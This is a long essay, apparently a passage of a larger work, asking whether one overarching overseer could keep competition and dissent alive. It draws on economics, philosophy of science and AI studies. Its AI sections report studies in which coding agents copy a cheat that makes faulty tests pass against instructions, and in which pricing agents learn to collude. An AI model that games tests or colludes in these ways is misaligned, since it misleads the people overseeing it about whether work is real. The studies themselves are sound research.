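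A singleton that owned everything would differ from an investor that owned only airlines. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, argue that when one industry expands, it raises the relative prices of what other industries sell, so an owner of all of them wants each to produce more. In an economy with very many industries, their model gives a firm's profit margin, as a share of its price, as

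(s + (1 − s)a − b) / θ

where s is the firm's share of its industry, a is the weight it gives its rivals' profits compared with its own, b is the weight it gives the profits of other industries, and θ measures how readily customers switch between industries.

Suppose each industry has five equal firms and θ is 3. With separate owners, the margin is about 7 per cent. If each firm gives its rivals' profits half the weight of its own, the margin rises to 20 per cent. If it also gives half weight to the profits of firms in every other industry, the margin falls to about 3 per cent, and if it gives full weight to all firms' profits, the margin is zero. The airline data fit this pattern, as common ownership within the industry was associated with higher fares and common ownership across industries with lower ones.

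A universal owner might therefore spare customers the usual harm of monopoly. But the firms in the last case are a team. They charge low prices because their owner gains from them, and none is trying to take customers from the others. If the owner were wrong about what customers wanted, no firm would have its own reason to discover the mistake.

### Arguing on instruction

An overseer whose agents all agree with it could order some of them to disagree. The Catholic Church did this for centuries by appointing an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested how well such a role works.

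One study compared people who heard a sincere dissenter with people who heard someone playing devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking, while the devil's advocate tended to prompt people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. Another study compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whom the others knew to hold the unpopular view. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three did. So announcing that someone was playing a role seems to have made their arguments less effective, whatever that person believed.

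Assigned opposition is still better than none in some settings. In the 1980s, studies of business decisions found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues had 201 employees and managers make a decision in groups of three. They found that real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop people from looking only for information that supported their first choice.

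Defence lawyers also argue on instruction, often well, but they gain by winning and can call witnesses and appeal. A devil's advocate in an experiment usually gets nothing for changing anyone's mind, so the experiments don't show whether a well-paid one would do better. The listeners were also people, who may discount an argument because of who is making it. A machine that judged arguments only on their merits would lose less by assigning the roles.

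Such a machine would still depend on the opponents finding the right arguments. Someone who sincerely holds an unusual view may have spent years collecting evidence for it, while an agent assigned that view starts with what its designer gave it.

### Models that think alike

Researchers can use language models to measure how much agents from different designers have in common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests with no single right answer, then used software to score how close the replies were in meaning. They gave each model the same request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers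 were that time is a river.

These figures may be weaker evidence than they seem that the Supreme Court's "independent centers of decisionmaking" would be scarce. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the scores lack a proper comparison, since two answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and many words. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither study measured how alike a group of people's answers would be.

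Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request about time with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 replies, but others compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the wording of the request reliably increased the variety. An overseer that wanted unusual ideas from such models could get more of them by rewording its requests, without building new models.

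For correcting mistakes, it matters more whether models make the same ones. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

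Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of the faults in a design. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If the second misses 60 per cent of the faults that the first missed, 6 per cent get past both, and adding a third checker of the same kind may help little. An overseer could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. These models came from rival companies. If a singleton trained all its agents on its own data, their errors might overlap more.

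### Rivals that learn not to fight

Agents with separate rewards may also learn not to compete because they do better that way. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program was rewarded only for its own profit, could not send messages to the others and started with no information about the market. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs had learned to keep prices high. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

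The programs captured roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. If two sellers would each earn 20 by competing and 50 by colluding perfectly, the programs would each earn roughly 41 to 47. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on the language model GPT-4 also learned to charge more than competitive prices, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how much more they charged.

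Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned to stop undercutting each other. However, the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing, so the finding is less certain than a laboratory result.

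A singleton could respond to collusion by changing the rewards or bringing in new sellers. This would be easier for it than for most governments, because it could inspect the programs and test them in simulated markets. But it would first have to notice the collusion, and high, steady prices can also result from high costs. Agents that had learned to collude over prices might also collude over research effort or criticism of one another's work.

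### Cheating that spreads

Agents that can see each other's work may lose their independence in a few minutes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. One test for each problem was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

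Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they worked in teams and could see a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who could see only honest work. Vaid then had an AI reviewer check each submission. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw those submissions still cheated. Agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission to cheat, or they may have learned from the record how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly.

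In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating considerably. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, though, cheating did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation.

These agents were teammates and nobody rewarded them for beating each other, so the study doesn't show what would happen in a contest. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that a program could pass only by cheating. But the results suggest an advantage in the secrecy that Arrow thought wasteful, because rival laboratories that hide their work can't copy one another's tricks. An overseer that made every team publish its progress would avoid some duplicated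 effort, but a hundred teams might end up making the same attempt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Different training can evidently produce agents that respond in opposite ways to the same opportunity to cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

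### Building agents that disagree

A designer could try to avoid all this by building agents with different values, training them on different material and keeping them apart. It wouldn't need to guess every useful difference in advance, since it could vary the training at random and see what emerged. If it governed people as well as machines, there would also be billions of agents whose values it had not chosen.

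It is less clear what the designer would do if an agent with different values won. However often AlphaStar's exploiters beat the main agents, DeepMind used those wins to improve the main agents and never meant to replace them with an exploiter. That is a sensible way to strengthen a program whose aim is settled. In a singleton that worked the same way, critics would make the overseer better at pursuing its existing goals but could not change them.

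StarCraft also has a score that both sides accept. Suppose an overseer asks ten agents with different values to design a school system and promises to use the winning design. The agents may disagree about whether schools should produce contented adults, skilled workers or independent thinkers, so whoever chooses the test decides much of the result. If the overseer chooses it, the agent whose values differ most from the overseer's may have little chance of winning.

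The overseer might let someone else judge the contest but keep the right to reject the winner. Suppose an agent values its favourite plan at 100 and a compromise that the overseer likes at 60, and would win with either. If it expects the overseer to reject the favourite half the time, leaving it with nothing, the favourite is worth only 50 on average, so it proposes the compromise. If all ten agents reason this way, the overseer will see ten similar plans and might conclude that the agents agreed. It would never have to reject a plan, and could truthfully say that it had accepted every result.

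To preserve the disagreement, the overseer would have to give up control of some decisions before it knew who would win. For example, it could give each group its own money and schools, and let parents choose among the schools. It would then have to let some children learn things it thought false, perhaps for the twenty years it might take to see how they turned out.

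## Can one decision-maker sincerely fund options it judges inferior?

An overseer has a selfish reason to fund a school it dislikes if it expects to learn something by doing so. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler can learn a machine's odds only by playing it, and each coin spent on learning could have gone into the best machine found so far.

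Suppose a funder can support either a known treatment that yields a benefit of 0.6 a year or an untested one that has a 20 per cent chance of yielding 1 a year and otherwise yields nothing. A one-year trial would show whether the untested treatment works. The expected benefit during the trial is 0.2, which is 0.4 less than the known treatment would yield. If the new treatment works, the funder switches to it and gains an extra 0.4 in each later year. With a 20 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 0.08 per later year, so the trial is worthwhile if more than five years remain after it.

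A singleton might do better here than most governments. A minister who cared only about the next four years would never run the trial, while an authority that expected to last for centuries would run it and try much less promising treatments too. If the chance of success was only 2 per cent, the trial would lose 0.58 and gain 0.008 a year, so the gains would still exceed the loss if at least 73 years remained.

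The mathematician John Gittins showed in the 1970s how to choose among many options when later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. Each option has a Gittins index, which is the fixed yearly payment that would leave the funder indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. If the funder can try only one option at a time, and the others don't change in the meantime, it should always pick the one with the highest index.

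For an option with a chance p of paying 1 every year, the index is p/(1 − (1 − p)d), where d is the value today of receiving 1 next year. If d is 0.9, the untested treatment has an index of 0.71. The known treatment's index is 0.6, so the funder should try the untested one first. If d is 0.8, the untested treatment's index falls to 0.56, and the funder should stay with the known treatment.

A funder that follows this rule pays for the option it judges best after counting what it might learn, so it never really pays for one it judges inferior.

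### Objections that no result can answer

The calculation assumes that the funder would switch if a trial went well enough. Suppose a monastery asks for money so that thirty people can spend their lives in prayer. If the funder doubts that the monks will keep to their routine, a trial can show whether they do. But if it thinks a life of prayer is worth little, even a successful trial won't give it a reason to switch. If it values a perfect monastery at 0.3 a year, it will return to the option worth 0.6 whatever the trial shows, so the trial is a waste however many years remain.

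It isn't always clear which kind of objection a funder has. Mill thought that people find out what a way of life is worth by living it, and a funder that watched the monks for a while might come to admire them. If it saw a 5 per cent chance that a year of watching would raise its valuation from 0.3 to 1, the trial would be worthwhile if at least 14 years remained afterwards. But it would have to admit that possibility beforehand and regard the change as a discovery. A machine built to pursue fixed goals might regard any change in its values as damage and avoid experiments that could cause one.

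### Giving up too soon

An open-minded funder can also settle permanently on the worse option. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that must choose between prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. Even if the shop follows the best possible policy, it may never learn which price is better.

To see why, suppose the known option pays 0.6 a year, as before. A new option pays 1 when it succeeds, and its success rate is either 80 or 20 per cent, which the funder initially considers equally likely. If the funder values a payoff next year at 80 per cent of the same payoff this year, it does best to try the new option and drop it as soon as failures outnumber successes. After a failure in the first year, for instance, the chance that the success rate is 80 per cent falls to 20 per cent, and the expected loss from another trial exceeds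 the expected gain.

An option that succeeds 80 per cent of the time still has a 25 per cent chance of falling behind at some point. The funder then returns to the known option and gets no more results from the new one, so it never discovers its mistake, even though it reasoned correctly at every step.

A more patient funder is less likely to drop the good option. If it waited until failures outnumbered successes by three, it would drop the good option less than 2 per cent of the time. Having several funders also helps. If five impatient funders ran separate trials without seeing one another's results, all five would drop it only about one time in a thousand.

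### One reviewer or several

A single funder could get some of the same protection from a team of reviewers, depending on how it combined their opinions. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) assume that everyone makes mistakes and compare two ways of organising reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, any reviewer can approve a project alone, and if the first reviewer rejects it, it goes to the next.

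Suppose two reviewers each independently approve 60 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. If both must approve, a good project passes 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and a bad one 9 per cent. If either may approve, a project fails only when both reject it, so a good project passes 84 per cent of the time and a bad one 51 per cent.

Which rule is better depends on how much good projects gain and bad ones lose. Suppose half of 100 projects are good. If each good project gains 10 and each bad one loses 10, the strict rule, which requires both reviewers to approve, gains 135 on average, and the loose rule, which lets either approve, gains 165. If each bad project loses 20 instead, the strict rule gains 90 and the loose rule loses 90. Research often looks more like a third case, in which a failure wastes a grant of 10 but a success is worth 50. The strict rule then gains 855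 and the loose rule gains 1,845.

A funder can also require reviewers within each agency to agree, while letting any agency fund a project on its own. With three agencies of two reviewers each, 74 per cent of good projects and 25 per cent of bad ones would get money, which is better on both counts than a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would screen projects almost perfectly, but the cost rises quickly.

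These sums hold only if reviewers make their mistakes independently, and reviewers trained by the same overseer might not. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz note that the arrangement of reviewers affects the mistakes individuals make as well as how those mistakes combine. A reviewer who knows that someone else will check a project may approve it more freely.

Sah and Stiglitz argue that a hierarchy would be equivalent to a polyarchy only with "hard and fast commitments not to intervene". Someone with the right to intervene also has an obligation to do so when things go wrong, and so must collect the information that shows when. Sah and Stiglitz therefore think it is misleading to argue, as a defender of a singleton could, that one authority can choose whichever arrangement works best because a hierarchy can always divide itself into independent units.

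The commitment might fail if an overseer reads the files of all three agencies, sees that two have turned down a project the third wants to fund, and cancels the grant for that reason. The overseer would then be requiring every agency's approval again, and would be cancelling the controversial projects that the three separate agencies were meant to make possible.

Sah and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to appointments. When one person chooses the next occupants of both posts, the two are more likely to be both competent or both incompetent than when each occupant chooses a successor. Even if the average results were equal, a cautious society would prefer separate appointments because they make it less likely that both posts go to incompetent people.

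### Why scientists should not all agree

Philosophers of science have studied how a community should divide its effort when nearly everyone favours the same theory. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that some scientists should work on a theory that looks less likely to be right, and that the desire for credit can lead them to do so.

For example, one theory of the structure of DNA might have a 70 per cent chance of being right and its only competitor 30 per cent. Ten scientists choose between them, and those who choose correctly will share a prize of 100. If all ten work on the favourite, each can expect 7, but the first to switch to the other theory can expect 30. People stop switching when seven work on the favourite and three on its competitor, because everyone then expects 10. The three who work on the competitor don't have to believe it is the better theory.

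Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg object that such models are fragile. The models assume that scientists know what all the others are working on and how likely each approach is to succeed. According to an account of their research, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg argue that slightly weakening these two assumptions leads to quite different behaviour. A central funder might know what everyone is working on better than any scientist does, and it could pay for a seven-to-three split directly. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

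Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, worried that scientists might share results too freely. In the early twentieth century, doctors disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study convinced most researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they largely abandoned the bacterial theory. The study was wrong, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did not overturn it until the 1980s.

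*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains and tests Zollman's model. Doctors choose between an old drug that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then looks at the results of the colleagues they are in touch with. If all the doctors see all the results, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the new drug, and then nobody collects the results that would correct them. If they form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug. The ring reaches the right answer more often but takes longer.

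Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other numbers and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard. Among ten doctors, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points if the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Among 100 doctors facing the original tiny difference, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.1 per cent of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

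Scientists needed a period of disagreement in all the models they examined. They think there are better ways to get it than keeping scientists ignorant, such as having some people keep testing a theory that looks worse. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists sometimes try the option that has done worse so far. The ring did better than the fully connected group when scientists did this 5 per cent of the time, but worse when they did it 35 per cent of the time.

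This helps the case for a central funder, which sees everyone's results. It could follow a rule of spending a third of its money on approaches that look worse, and might do so more willingly than scientists would, because a scientist who tests an unpromising drug accepts probably worse results while others share the benefit. But every doctor in these models agrees about what counts as success, so the models don't cover a funder that objects to the monastery's purpose.

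### Paying for people instead of projects

A funder can also choose people instead of judging projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, supports biologists for years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at their first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, mostly pays for specific projects, with shorter grants and stricter renewals.

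*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. After adjusting for earlier differences, the researchers estimated that HHMI's support led scientists to publish 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more papers among the most-cited 1 per cent. The HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

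The blog Nintil doubts that the support caused so large a difference. The HHMI scientists had more than twice as many of the most-cited papers before their appointment. HHMI's judges may also have noticed promise that doesn't appear in publication records, since the study's statistical model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in who was chosen. A simpler method, less affected by trends that began before the appointments, gives 43 per cent instead of 96.

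Even 43 per cent would be a large gain from giving up some control. But HHMI chose scientists it admired and trusted them with projects it hadn't examined, so it wasn't funding anything it thought inferior. An overseer could do the same for researchers who shared its values without ever supporting one who didn't.

NIH has its own version, the Pioneer Award, which gives scientists a large sum for five years. Nintil reports that ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers for the same money, although the Pioneers' best papers attracted more citations. About 80 per cent of the applicants who didn't win the award pursued their ideas anyway, at least in part, with other grants or without funding. If one office had controlled all the grants, those applicants could have won one only by persuading the office that had already rejected them.

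### Drawing lots

Some funders have stopped trusting their own rankings. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by removing proposals that don't qualify and drawing lots among the rest. A funder could also fund the few best proposals directly and use the draw for the others, or give more tickets to the proposals it prefers. If reviewers can't tell which of the remaining proposals are better, the draw doesn't lower the quality of what gets funded, and it saves them a lot of argument.

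The funder's values influence the outcome again when it decides who can enter the draw. A panel that must find each proposal worthwhile will exclude the monastery. Without a panel, the draw would admit the monastery but also any other scheme anyone submitted, including many that their proposers wouldn't bother to carry out. A better test might be the one in Archipelago, where a group only has to find enough members.

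### Money beyond recall

Even if a yearly lottery is fair, an overseer that disliked the winners could stop holding it. A funder that expects to lose patience later therefore has a reason to give the money now, as a single endowment. A fund of 100 that earns 3 per cent a year can pay the monks 3 a year for ever, without their having to ask again.

If a singleton endowed projects it judged inferior, it would have to create a court it didn't control to stop it from taking the endowments back. English monasteries lived for centuries on endowments that their donors could not reclaim, but between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed more than 800 religious houses and took their land. In 1819, the US Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking over Dartmouth College, ruling that the college's charter was a contract the state had to honour. The college was safe because the state did not control the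 Court.

Money that nobody can redirect may also outlast its purpose. In the 1720s Thomas Betton, a London merchant, left half the income from his estate to ransom British captives in North Africa. Captives became scarce, the money piled up, and in the 1840s the courts gave it to schools. Somebody probably needs the power to redirect such money, but an overseer with that power could also declare that a monastery had outlived its purpose.

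An endowment that does well creates a different problem, because it could eventually threaten the singleton's supremacy. Suppose a fund starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and grows by 5 per cent a year, while total wealth grows by 3 per cent. It will hold about 7 per cent after a century and 47 per cent after two. The singleton would have to limit the fund at some point, and everyone who depended on the fund would know that from the start.

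### Shares for views the funder rejects

A funder that isn't sure of its own values has a reason to support the monastery even if it would learn nothing from it, because the monks may be right. In 2009 Bostrom described a "moral parliament", an idea he was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in one moral theory and 40 per cent confident in another imagines a parliament with delegates in those proportions, and does whatever the delegates would agree on.

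If the majority always won, the larger party would never need to compromise. Bostrom therefore has the delegates bargain as though each party's chance of winning a vote equalled its share of the seats. For example, a party with 60% of the seats might value winning one vote at 10 and a second at 1, while a party with the other 40% values winning them at 2 and 10. If they leave both votes to chance, the larger party can expect 6.6 and the smaller one 4.8. If they agree that each wins the vote it values more, both get 10.

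This could lead a funder to support a way of life it thinks is probably mistaken. But each view's number of seats depends on how confident the funder is in it, so a view the funder is certain is wrong gets none. The funder also has to imagine what the delegates would say, and may be bad at imagining people it disagrees with.

The alternative is to give real power to people who hold the different views. In 2026 a researcher used several simple models to estimate how many people should share power if very rapid progress in AI concentrated it. He or she suggested between 10,000 and a million. In one model, a few people have the right values and would use distant galaxies to promote those values. A few others want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, and everyone else cares mainly about resources closer to home. The first two groups divide the distant galaxies, so most of the value of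 the future depends on the first group's share.

If one person in 10,000 has the right values, a randomly chosen sole ruler would almost certainly lack them. If power were shared among 10,000 randomly chosen people, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them had those values. That person would control only some of the resources, but that share could be enough, because hardly anyone else would want the distant resources.

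Sharing power also lets people pay together for things they all value slightly. Suppose 1,000 people each think that money spent on a common project does 1 per cent as much good as money spent on their own favourite cause. If everyone contributes $1, the project receives $1,000, which each person values as much as $10 spent on their favourite cause. A sole ruler with the same preferences as one of these people would spend everything on the favourite cause.

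Putting more people in power also raises the chance that one of them would destroy everything. The researcher added this risk, guessing that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people would do this, and found that having more than about 10,000 people in power did more harm than good. An overseer might avoid this trade-off by preventing destruction while letting many people decide how to use their own shares. This is a good argument for bounded competition, provided the overseer actually leaves the shares alone.

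All these rates are guesses. The researcher's estimate of the share of people with the right values ranges from one in four to one in a million, and the researcher suspects that the best number of people is higher than the models' results. The models assume that those in power differ as much as randomly chosen people do, but people who seized power together would probably be much more alike.

A sole ruler could ask AI systems to find the best case for every known set of values. The researcher thinks this might do as much good as sharing power with people who champion those values, but guesses that only between one person in 10 and one in 10,000 would do it. The ruler would also have to be willing to be persuaded. The researcher expects a ruler surrounded by dependants to hear few serious challenges, and thinks much of the benefit of honest disagreement would come from sharing power with the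 first tens or hundreds of people.

Governments sometimes pay for teaching that many of their members think is false. Since 1917 the Dutch constitution has required the state to fund religious primary schools on the same terms as public ones. The state inspects these schools and sets standards for them, but it doesn't have to agree with what they teach about God. Secular politicians had resisted this funding for decades, but agreed to it when the religious parties agreed in return to give all men the vote. Each side accepted something it had opposed because it needed the other's support to change the constitution. A world republic might contain parties that needed one another in this way, but a single machine wouldn't need anyone's vote. It would fund such schools only if it doubted its own judgement or thought parents had a right to choose.

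## Can competition stay open when the top position is closed?

The Dutch parties could bargain because neither side held power permanently. A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, so no company, region or movement inside it can grow strong enough to replace it. This rules out rival armies and lawmakers. It probably also rules out building a second superintelligent machine with its own goals, since the second might outgrow the first. Bakers, novelists and most drug companies could still compete freely.

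The difficult cases are technologies that could threaten a singleton but also have ordinary uses. Bostrom suggests that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form, but cryptography also protects bank payments and medical records. A singleton that wanted to be certain of keeping its position would have to decide how much cryptography to allow.

The people in power can still change when the top position is closed. Bostrom allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals. In a world republic, voters could elect a new government every four years, even though nobody could replace the republic itself. If the singleton were a single machine that made the decisions itself, challengers would have no office to compete for.

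Immanuel Kant feared that a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. He expected its laws to lose their force as its territory grew, until it collapsed into anarchy. Good enough surveillance could prevent that collapse and allow the despotism to last.

### Rulers who fear inventions

Critics can argue that an overseer will suppress the most useful inventions, because these are the most likely to change who holds power. Some past rulers did this. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

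*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a ruler who lives off taxes and can adopt a better technology at no cost. Adopting it raises output, which pleases the citizens and brings in more tax. But it also causes upheaval, which can make the ruler easier to overthrow. For example, if a ruler with thirty regiments knows that three of ten provinces are restless, he can station ten regiments in each of the three. If new industries might stir up unrest anywhere, he has to spread the regiments across all ten provinces, with only three in each. Acemoglu and Robinson call the resulting reluctance to adopt the technology a political replacement effect, by analogy with Arrow's monopolist.

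Suppose a new technology would raise output by 10 per cent, and the value of holding power from 100 to 110. A ruler with no advantage over challengers might have a 50 per cent chance of keeping power after adopting it and 40 per cent after blocking it, because citizens want the extra output. Adopting is worth 55 on average and blocking 40, so this ruler adopts. A better-established ruler might have a 60 per cent chance after adopting and 70 per cent after blocking. Adopting is worth 66 on average and blocking 70, so this ruler blocks. A ruler whom nobody can remove gets 110 by adopting and 100 by blocking, and so adopts.

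Rulers are therefore most likely to block change when they are fairly well established but still afraid of losing power. This helps the case for a singleton, because a true singleton would be completely secure. Acemoglu and Robinson think the model may explain why Britain's landowners, whose power the House of Lords protected, tolerated factories that the Russian and Austrian monarchs feared. They call these interpretations speculative, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a ruling class that allowed change felt safe.

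A singleton that felt even slightly insecure could be worse than an ordinary state, because it would lack the foreign threats that discourage rulers from blocking new technology. Suppose the ruler who blocked also has a stronger neighbour, and would have a 50 per cent chance of avoiding conquest with the old technology and 55 per cent with the new one. Adopting is now worth 36.3 and blocking 35, so the ruler adopts. Russia's rulers began building railways in earnest after losing the Crimean War, and Japan's leaders turned to industry after an American fleet arrived in 1853. In the model, a newcomer who overthrows a ruler adopts whatever that ruler had blocked. A singleton's subjects could not expect a foreign threat or a new ruler to end the blocking.

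The model also assumes that the ruler wants more tax revenue. A benevolent singleton would also have reason to welcome growth, since its people would be better off. But a world government whose main aim is to last, like the one Hanson imagines on Overcoming Bias, might gain very little from a new industry.

Acemoglu and Robinson find that rulers are also more likely to block new technology when power brings large rewards that don't grow with the economy. If a ruler values tax income at 1 and the other rewards of power at 99, a 10 per cent rise in output raises the total only from 100 to 100.1. That ruler would block a technology that added much more than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of losing power. So a singleton that valued its position this highly would have to be almost perfectly secure before it stopped blocking useful inventions.

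A singleton might be secure only because it blocked new technologies, whereas Britain's landowners were secure without banning railways. The model takes a ruler's degree of security as given. If a singleton stayed safe by banning private encryption, it could not lift the ban just because it felt safe.

### Promises that stop making sense

An overseer that doesn't want to block anything may still be unable to make people trust its promises. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that the best plan for a government can stop being the best once people have acted on it, a problem known as time inconsistency. One of their examples is building on a flood plain. Suppose houses there would be worth 5 to their owners, floods would do 20 of damage to them, and flood defences would cost the government 10. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces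 that it will not pay for defences. But once the houses exist, it makes sense to spend 10 to save 20. People foresee this and build, which leaves society 5 worse off than if nobody had built.

Patents create the same temptation. Once someone has invented a product, the public would gain if everybody could copy it immediately, but people who expected this would invent less. An overseer that promised to let winners keep their profits would be tempted to break that promise after every success. It would also be tempted to rescue every competitor that failed, which is how soft budget constraints arise.

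The government in Kydland and Prescott's model pursues one agreed goal throughout and knows what its actions will do. Stokey (2003), in *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the time-inconsistency problem arises even in a society of identical households with no greedy despot. So a wise, benevolent singleton whose goals never changed would face it too.

Governments try to bind themselves with constitutions, courts and independent agencies. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, a government can reduce unemployment only by making prices rise faster than people expect. People come to expect this, so inflation ends up higher and unemployment stays the same. Many governments have since let independent central banks set interest rates, as Britain did in 1997. But British law still allows the Treasury to take control of rates in extreme economic circumstances if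 Parliament approves.

### What bound the English kings

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways for a ruler to make promises believable. The ruler can build up a record of keeping them, or accept rules that prevent breaking them. A good record seldom lasted, because wars made rulers desperate for money. England's Stuart kings forced their subjects to lend to them, and did not repay a loan of 1617 until 1628. James I promised to sell only a fixed number of baronetcies, at £1,095 each, but then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. A singleton would have no foreign wars to pay for, so it might find a good record easier to keep.

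In 1688 James II lost the English throne to William of Orange and his wife Mary. North and Weingast argue that the settlement that followed made the Crown's promises believable. The king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer dismiss judges at will, and Parliament could check how he spent the money. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which suggests that lenders had become much more confident of repayment.

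Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but find very few new rules in the settlement. A fourteenth-century law had already called for annual parliaments, and Parliament had abolished the king's special courts in 1641. In their view, the revolution changed Parliament's ability to enforce the law. Other critics point out that interest rates did not fall sharply after the revolution, as they should have if lending to the government had suddenly become safe.

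Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, emphasises a different change, Parliament's greater power to withhold revenue from the king. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life, but it first gave William the customs duties for only six months. Adjusting for how soon Parliament could withhold revenue, Cox estimates that it could threaten about 7 per cent of James's income and 69 per cent of William's. Parliament became much more willing to grant taxes, and by 1700 receipts were three times their average before the revolution. Cox argues that closer audits would have been wasted without this power to punish.

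These scholars disagree about which rules mattered, but they all describe a Parliament that could punish a king for breaking them. North and Weingast note that Parliament's side had already removed two kings, so the threat to do it again was credible. They also think the first uprising would probably have failed if the king had had a standing army. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred kings from keeping one in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

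### Who could punish a singleton?

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) argues that a ruler can gain by creating a court that could bring him down. In Myerson's model, challengers appear at random, and a ruler needs captains to fight them. The captains will fight only if they trust him to pay them afterwards. If they meet regularly at court, they can find out when he has cheated one of them, and all of them can refuse to fight the next challenger.

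For example, a ruler might collect 100 a year and promise his captains 20 of it. A challenger appears about once every five years, and the ruler wins half of these battles with his captains' help and none without it. If he discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, keeping his promise is worth about 533 to him and breaking it 400. If no challenger ever appears, keeping it is worth 1,600 and breaking it 2,000. A singleton that faced no challengers would lack this reason to keep its promises.

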